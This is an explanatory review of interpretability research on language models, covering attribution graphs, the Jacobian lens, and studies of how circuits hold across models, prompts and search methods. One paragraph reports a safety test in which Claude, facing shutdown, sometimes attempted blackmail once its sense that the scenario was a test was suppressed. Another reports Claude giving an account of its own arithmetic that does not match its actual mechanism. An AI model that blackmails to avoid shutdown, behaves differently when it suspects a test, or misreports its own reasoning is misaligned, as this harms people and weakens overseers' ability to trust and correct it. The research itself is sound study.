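The same feature is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model has to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995, and the graph includes the addition features along with features related to the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Nikankin and colleagues, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, had studied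 only explicit arithmetic. This example shows that a component found in explicit arithmetic can do the same calculation elsewhere, although it remains unclear how a citation triggers addition.

The feature can also supply an intermediate result. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to write "9", but other features detect that a multiplication follows and help pass the 9 to that step, and the model correctly answers 27.

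When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the one, and adding the tens. The graph for this prompt showed the same two paths as before and nothing resembling the school method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and that training separately produced the method it actually uses.

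### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter and cover only a small part of what the model does on each prompt. They show that a mechanism exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku but don't show how often the model uses it.

One reason for the failures is error nodes, which account for the model activity that the features don't reconstruct. Nobody can interpret these nodes, so a graph in which they carry much of the signal may miss the mechanism altogether. The dictionary may also split one concept into several narrow features, which makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism. Even a successful graph must be heavily simplified before a person can read it, and researchers use subjective judgment to decide which features to group.

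The graphs take attention patterns as given, which leaves a more specific gap in another of the cases. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features in all three languages, and 20 of the 27 features in the shared groups were active for all three prompts. In separate tests on translated paragraphs, it shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, one of the study's few comparisons of model size. But a crucial step, from the antonym features to those for "large", seems to work by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph can't show.

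The same gap would be serious in the multiple-choice, box and belief circuits, which all depend on attending to the right word. For the box task, an attribution graph of this kind could show what information a head copies from "apple" but not why it attended to "apple" instead of "computer". Hanna and colleagues note that newer work tries to address this gap by adding features for attention and the residual stream.

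### Tracing features in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights, but they can use the same method on open models with circuit-tracer, a free library that Hanna and colleagues published in 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two did the work through an Anthropic fellowship. They tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier open-source work on feature circuits had 2 billion.

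The library builds a graph from a single prompt. By default, it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if a smaller set covers 95% of the probability. Users can then prune the graph, label and group the features, and change a feature's value to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The website Neuronpedia offers the same tools without programming. In one example, the software traces how Gemma 2 2B continues "The keys on the cabinet", where the verb has to agree with "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet".

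The library works only on models that have suitable transcoders, which someone must first train. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe and expensive to train. The library's graphs have the same problems with attention and error nodes as the graphs for Claude.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a way to see a model's intermediate steps with less compute. They looked for directions that tend to make the model say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text, rather than training a dictionary.

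Their method improves on the logit lens, which Wiegreffe and colleagues had used on Olmo. The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers, where the stream represents information differently. The new method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, corrects for this by first translating the stream into the form it would take at the end. For each layer n, it calculates

J_n = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_n(t)

where h_n(t) is the residual stream after layer n at token t, and h_final(t′) is the final stream at the same token or a later one, t′. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in the first would alter the second. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 varied prompts, so it mostly cancels out whatever is particular to one context. The lens then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

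scores at layer n = softmax(W · norm(J_n · h_n))

where W is the output matrix and norm is the usual rescaling before it. If J_n left the stream unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Each row of W · J_n, called a J-lens vector, is a direction that corresponds to one token. There are more of these vectors than the stream has dimensions, so without a limit on how many are used, they could describe almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be produced by adding together a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the closest point in this set. These parts account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

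To intervene, they swap two concepts. If the stream has a coordinate of 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant" (invented numbers), they change these to 1 and 5 and leave everything else alone. In symbols,

h_new = h + V(swapped c − c)

where V contains the two J-lens vectors and c the two coordinates. Distributed alignment search, the method used on Alpaca, trains its directions to make a swap succeed. J-lens vectors come from a fixed calculation on unrelated text, which leaves much less room for finding a convenient but unused pathway. They do favour particular output words by design, however, so a swap that makes the model say the new word would not be surprising. The more interesting tests are those in which it has to say something else.

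### Swapping the intermediate step

One such test uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, such swaps made the expected new answer the most likely 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

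This experiment has the same weakness as the California one, because the vector for "ant" might partly encode "6". To check, the researchers swapped the answers directly, "8" for "6", and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers. If the animal vectors worked only by carrying the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers. The two-step explanation is therefore better supported for these models than for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

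The rhyme result also held up with the new method. Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight", and "fight" appeared in the J-lens at the start of that line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme again affected the wording before it. In Opus 4.5, the J-lens showed the steps of "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" in order, with 21 reaching the top of the list first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers.

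The model can also use a single vector to answer several kinds of question. Swapping the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the vectors for the words. The helix found in open models makes the second explanation plausible, because it combines several waves rather than giving each number a separate direction.

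### A small part with a large effect

The J-space makes up little of the model's activity, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the rest would work just as well. They computed a direction for each concept by averaging activations on prompts about it, without using the J-lens. They then split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport, for example, and then name it. The other used 90 two-step questions.

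| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest words | New answer to the two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounts for only about 6 to 7% of the variance in the first experiment and 10 to 15% in the second, but it produces most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

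Some tasks hardly use the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 is given a passage in Spanish, it represents "Spanish" in the J-space regardless of the task. After researchers swapped this for "French", the model identified the passage as French, named Victor Hugo as an author in that language and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar for all eight passages tested.

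When the model only has to break lines at the right width, the J-lens shows no numbers, and swapping numbers in the J-space has no effect. When the model is asked how long the line is, the character count appears in the J-space, and swapping it changes the answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues infer that routine processing can bypass the J-space, but that reporting a fact or using it in a new way requires the J-space.

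To test this more broadly, they removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarizing and writing sonnets. Performance barely changed on classifying sentiment, finding an answer in a passage and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The letter-selecting circuits in Chinchilla and Llama may therefore have counterparts in Claude that the J-lens would largely miss. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

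The J-space also has limited capacity. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the J-lens at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. But soon after Sonnet 4.5 began reading a list of 80 animals, the lens showed nearly all of them, including those the model had not read yet. The model seems to represent the category rather than remember each item. The J-lens gives useful readings from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output, where it mostly shows the next word.

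In one safety test, Claude acts as an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

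### What outside researchers made of the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace from a theory of consciousness. In that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They found some support for the comparison in the model's weights, since the MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and a small set of attention heads passes these vectors between tokens. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

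Anthropic published responses from three invited groups of researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but point out that Claude largely lacks the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought going in the brain. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness don't consider the case for a global workspace conclusive.

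The third response, the most relevant to circuits, is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the Chinchilla study. Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. He is less sure of the finer claims about how that memory is structured. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, partly because many ideas don't correspond to a single token. He also doubts the size of the blackmail effect. Removing the vector for "fake" makes the model less likely to write the word, and what the model writes affects what it does next, so the result may not depend only on its unspoken reasoning.

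Nanda distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding the algorithm that computes them, and places the J-lens firmly in the first category. The J-lens can show that "spider" comes before "8", but not which heads and MLPs turn one into the other. Gurnee and colleagues likewise say they haven't identified what brings a concept into the J-space. In that respect, their results are closer to the Alpaca study than to the 72-head circuit in Llama-7B.

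Nanda and two junior researchers also repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 short prompts to calculate the lens. He reports that the core claims held. Anthropic had given Nanda an advance draft, but the replication is still the first substantial check by people outside the company. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* also works through a smaller example on an open model.

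Nanda's results on Qwen, an open model, support two-step recall with one reservation. Nanda considered a simpler explanation for questions such as the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might represent a general "Frenchness" and, separately, the need for a capital, then add the two to get "Paris" without representing "France" as an intermediate step. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well in the middle layers. In the Claude models, swapping the country worked much better there, which counts against the simpler explanation. On some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined, however, the two swaps worked about equally well.

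## Do circuits hold across model sizes, prompts and methods?

Nanda tested the J-lens by repeating its main experiments on one other model. Other researchers have compared the circuits behind simple tasks across many models, sets of prompts or search methods. They find that a circuit's main steps carry over between models better than its individual components do, and that the choice of prompts and search method affects the result more than most circuit studies acknowledge.

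### From 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Lieberum and colleagues couldn't compare circuits in models of different sizes, because only the largest Chinchilla model could pick the letter of the correct answer. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses four tasks that small models can also do. One is the Mary and John task. The other three are picking "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject.

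Tigges and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. Its developers saved 154 copies of each model during training, so researchers can follow a circuit as it develops. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Tigges and colleagues scored the connections in each copy with a gradient method and took as the circuit the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. For the 6.9B and 12B models, they measured only the models' answers, because searching for circuits would have taken too much computation.

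Models of different sizes learned each task after training on roughly the same amount of text. Above a certain size, larger models learned no faster, and the 6.9B and 12B models learned the Mary and John task more slowly than the 410M to 2.8B models. The attention heads behind these abilities also emerged at similar points in training. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. Name mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models' improvement on the Mary and John task.

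Individual attention heads did not always keep their roles during training. In Pythia-160M, L4 H6 began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped abruptly at 30 billion. Late in training, the head that contributed most to continuing sequences, such as "11" to "12", lost that role as another head took it over. The model's performance on the tasks didn't drop.

To find out whether the procedure had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues measured each step of the Mary and John circuit. For each step, they calculated

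importance of a step = effect of ablating the heads assigned to it ÷ effect of ablating everything that could act at that point.

Most of these ratios were above 50%, and those for the last step, where heads act directly on the logits, were above 70%. The ratios stayed fairly steady through training, even when heads swapped roles, and were high in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The order of steps therefore seems more stable than the list of heads, although at a ratio of 50%, half of the effect comes from components outside the account.

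Some details also vary between models. Pythia-160M's circuit lacks the duplicate token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Pythia's circuits also include heads that lower the score of repeated words, which helps because the repeated name is the wrong answer. The corresponding heads in GPT-2 small, the negative name movers, hurt performance.

Larger models use more heads and MLPs for the same task. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72 for the Mary and John task and for verb forms, 0.9 for years and 0.6 for pronouns. These figures come from only a few models. Larger models also have more components overall, so the correlations don't show that the circuit takes up a growing share of the model.

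Tigges and colleagues note that all their models come from one family, and warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways. Their study is good evidence that simple circuits carry over from small models to somewhat larger ones, but it can't show what happens with abilities that only larger models have.

### Models whose heads share keys and values

Every attention head in Pythia has its own query, key and value. Qwen2.5 and many other recent models use grouped-query attention, in which each head has its own query but shares keys and values with other heads. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads per layer and four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. Heads that share a set can attend to different tokens, but they copy from the same values. This saves memory because the model stores fewer keys and values while generating text.

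In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that this design affects circuits more than model size does. The study compares three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models on the Mary and John task, on continuing a random sequence that has appeared before, and on recalling facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance and counted how many removals caused 80% damage to performance.

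| Model | Mary and John | Repeated sequence | Facts that the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(Pythia-160M can't continue the sequences in the first place, so its figure in that column means little.)

Within each family, the counts don't rise steadily with size, which supports part of the argument. The gap between the families is large, but the study can't show that grouped-query attention causes it. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the families also differ in training data, training method and tokenizer. The factual prompts also differ, since Pythia completed sentences and Qwen2.5 answered questions. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training matching models with and without it.

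The counts may not be comparable. Venkatesh explains the Qwen2.5 results by noting that removing one shared set of values disrupts every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B six heads share each set, so six removals could disrupt as many as 36 heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. On the Mary and John task, a single removal in Qwen2.5-7B could disrupt seven heads, compared with three in Pythia-6.9B. When heads are counted instead of removals, Qwen2.5 has the lower count only on the facts task, and that result depends on which facts the test includes. On all the facts that Pythia-6.9B knows, including harder ones, four removals were enough.

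Another reason for doubt is that the critical heads in the two larger Qwen2.5 models are in the first layer, both for the names and for the facts. Almost anything the model does could depend on heads that early, so removing them may damage the model generally without showing where it picks a name. Venkatesh's control experiments removed heads from other layers, so they don't rule this out.

Venkatesh also reports that the way Qwen2.5 recalls facts changes suddenly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The evidence is inconsistent, because the paper states in one place that the smallest model needs eight removals and in another that it needs one. Another measurement does suggest a difference. Removing attention in the first layer lowered accuracy on facts by 36% in the smallest model and by 97% and 93% in the two larger models.

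### Circuits that serve every task

A component is necessary for a task if removing it ruins the answer, but it may be equally necessary for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were the Mary and John task, addition, true-or-false expressions, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

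For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every component and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. They then measured consistency, or whether the same components recur from prompt to prompt, as

reuse = average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit,

and specificity, or whether the circuit serves its own task in particular, as

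gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing the other tasks' circuits.

| What the circuit consists of | Median reuse | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs are very consistent across prompts, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task about as much as removing its own. With circuits made of neurons, removing the task's own circuit does far more damage, but hardly any of the important neurons recur from one prompt to the next. The bag-of-heuristics account of arithmetic would predict this low overlap for addition, because each sum uses the neurons whose rules fit it. Li and Subramani also tested sparse dictionary features on Gemma 2 2B and got much the same results as with neurons.

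The larger circuits overlap mainly because they contain the same MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to all six task circuits, and 14 of them are MLPs. The other three are attention heads. One attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever words matter for the task. Addition was a partial exception. Removing the components found in its circuit but not in another task's circuit lowered accuracy by 95% on addition but by only 25% on the other tasks.

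This criticism applies less directly to circuits that researchers traced by hand. Llama-7B's box circuit, for instance, has 72 heads and no MLPs, and makes up a much smaller part of the model. But Prakash and colleagues compared it with random sets of heads, not with circuits for other tasks, so their controls can't show how specific it is to its task either.

### One task, several mechanisms

Most circuit studies average their measurements over many prompts, which makes sense only if the model handles all of them in the same way. To test what happens when it doesn't, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using a mixture of addition and box prompts. Here a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component ablated.

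| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its connections, 28% appear in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for boxes, and 2% in neither. The search combined two mechanisms, but the faithfulness score did not show this.

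The same thing could happen within one task. Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. They made 136 pairwise comparisons across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 43, each version's circuit worked on the other version. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did.

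These numbers somewhat overstate the problem, because a circuit counted as failing whenever its shortfall was statistically significant, even if it was small. A one-way failure can also mean that one version needs everything the other does and a little more. But some shortfalls are large. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list has a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 when the question is about the eighth object. Circuits for neighbouring places in the list share 60 to 76% of their combined connections, while those for the first and eighth share 41%. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that the mix of retrieval mechanisms depends on an item's place in the list.

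Rai, Geva and Yao suggest grouping prompts by which connections seem to matter for each prompt, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms that still need testing.

### Which search methods find the best circuits

Two methods can also find different circuits on the same prompts. Li and Subramani used two fast methods that score all components at once. The circuits the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, since circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56 when both were found with the better known method.

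Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark to compare such methods on equal terms. It covers the Mary and John task, two-digit arithmetic, the colour questions and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each method, they build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculate

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) ÷ (full model − empty circuit),

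where each term is a logit difference and the empty circuit has every component ablated. One overall score is the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect 1, so lower is better. A second score rewards circuits for doing the task well, even if they do it better than the model. The table gives the first score for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Mary and John | Arithmetic | Colours | Easy science | Hard science |
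|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The version with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between the original and the corrupted prompt, which makes the estimate more accurate. It did best on average across all models and both scores, although the simpler version did slightly better on the colours and the hard science questions in Llama. Scoring whole components did much worse, partly because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing connections.

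Measuring each connection's effect exactly was too slow for Gemma and Llama, and it wasn't reliably better in the smaller models where it could be run. On the Mary and John task it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen, where integrated gradients scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues could run the exact method on only a small number of examples, which may explain some of this. It also tests each connection on its own, as the gradient methods do. A method that trains masks, as edge pruning does, came close to the best scores on the Mary and John task in these two models but needed too much memory for the larger ones.

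A near-perfect score of 0.01 doesn't guarantee that the very small circuits researchers usually interpret match the model. The benchmark weights circuits by size, so those with up to 5% of the connections account for only 5% of the total area, and those with more than half of the connections account for half of it.

Another part of the benchmark compares methods for finding variables. Distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse dictionaries did no better than the model's raw activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the search matched a variable for the position of the right answer to a science question 84% of the time at its best layer, compared with 82% for raw activations and 67% for dictionary features. The search trains on the same measure that the benchmark scores, so these results don't show whether it sometimes relies on pathways that the model normally doesn't use.

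A benchmark ranks methods but doesn't test whether the best circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set three strict requirements. The circuit should be as likely to outperform the model as to do worse, what remains after removing it should not predict the model's performance, and it should have no unnecessary connections. Two circuits built by hand into small networks met all three. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, the one for repeating sequences met two requirements and the one for completing programming documentation met one. The circuits for the Mary and John task and for later years met none, but the discovered circuits were still far better than random ones.

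### Self-repair

Removing a circuit may leave some of the ability behind. One reason is self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are the best-known example. McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, which has 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a person plays. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then compared the layer's direct effect on the answer's logit with the total effect of removing it.

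For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, as it was for the two strongest components in Chinchilla 70B. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. On one prompt, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the answer's logit more than it normally does. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these effects are strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

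Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit, and later layers restore 70% of that when that layer is removed. Removing it then lowers the logit by only 0.6, so ranking layers by ablation puts it below a layer that adds 1.0 and has no backup. An automated search that removes components one after another has a further problem, because after the first few removals it is measuring a network that has already adjusted.

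Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so this can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that still work when a component fails.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair of single heads on ordinary text in models from several families, including Llama-7B. They define it as

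self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

Some of this happens because the model divides the residual stream by its size in the final rescaling. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream smaller, so the division boosts everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation changes the stream's size most, which is another reason to avoid it.

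Another part of self-repair comes from components that offset the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to self-repair often offset at least 10% of the direct effect of L30 H8.

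Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit searches still work reasonably well, because a few components matter far more than the rest and usually stand out even if ablation understates their effect. Searches are less reliable for borderline components, and single ablations can rank backup heads badly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by their importance to the Mary and John task, first in the intact model and then by how much their importance grew after the three main name movers were ablated. A known backup head ranked above another head with probability 0.60 in the first ranking and 0.94 in the second, where 0.5 is chance.

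Researchers still disagree about whether self-repair has a single explanation. Rushing and Nanda thought this unlikely, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that later components already counteract a signal, and that their response changes in proportion to how much of the signal an intervention removes. This rule fitted 68 of the 81 later directions they tested in Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, and seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small.

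*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that counterweights may be only part of the explanation. After the first ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M, the heads that suppress copied words had almost stopped suppressing them, as counterweights would. But backup heads also contributed more with each removal. If the Pythia models in Venkatesh's comparison compensate in the same way, this could partly explain why disabling them took so many removals, but nobody has compared the strength of self-repair in Pythia and Qwen2.5.
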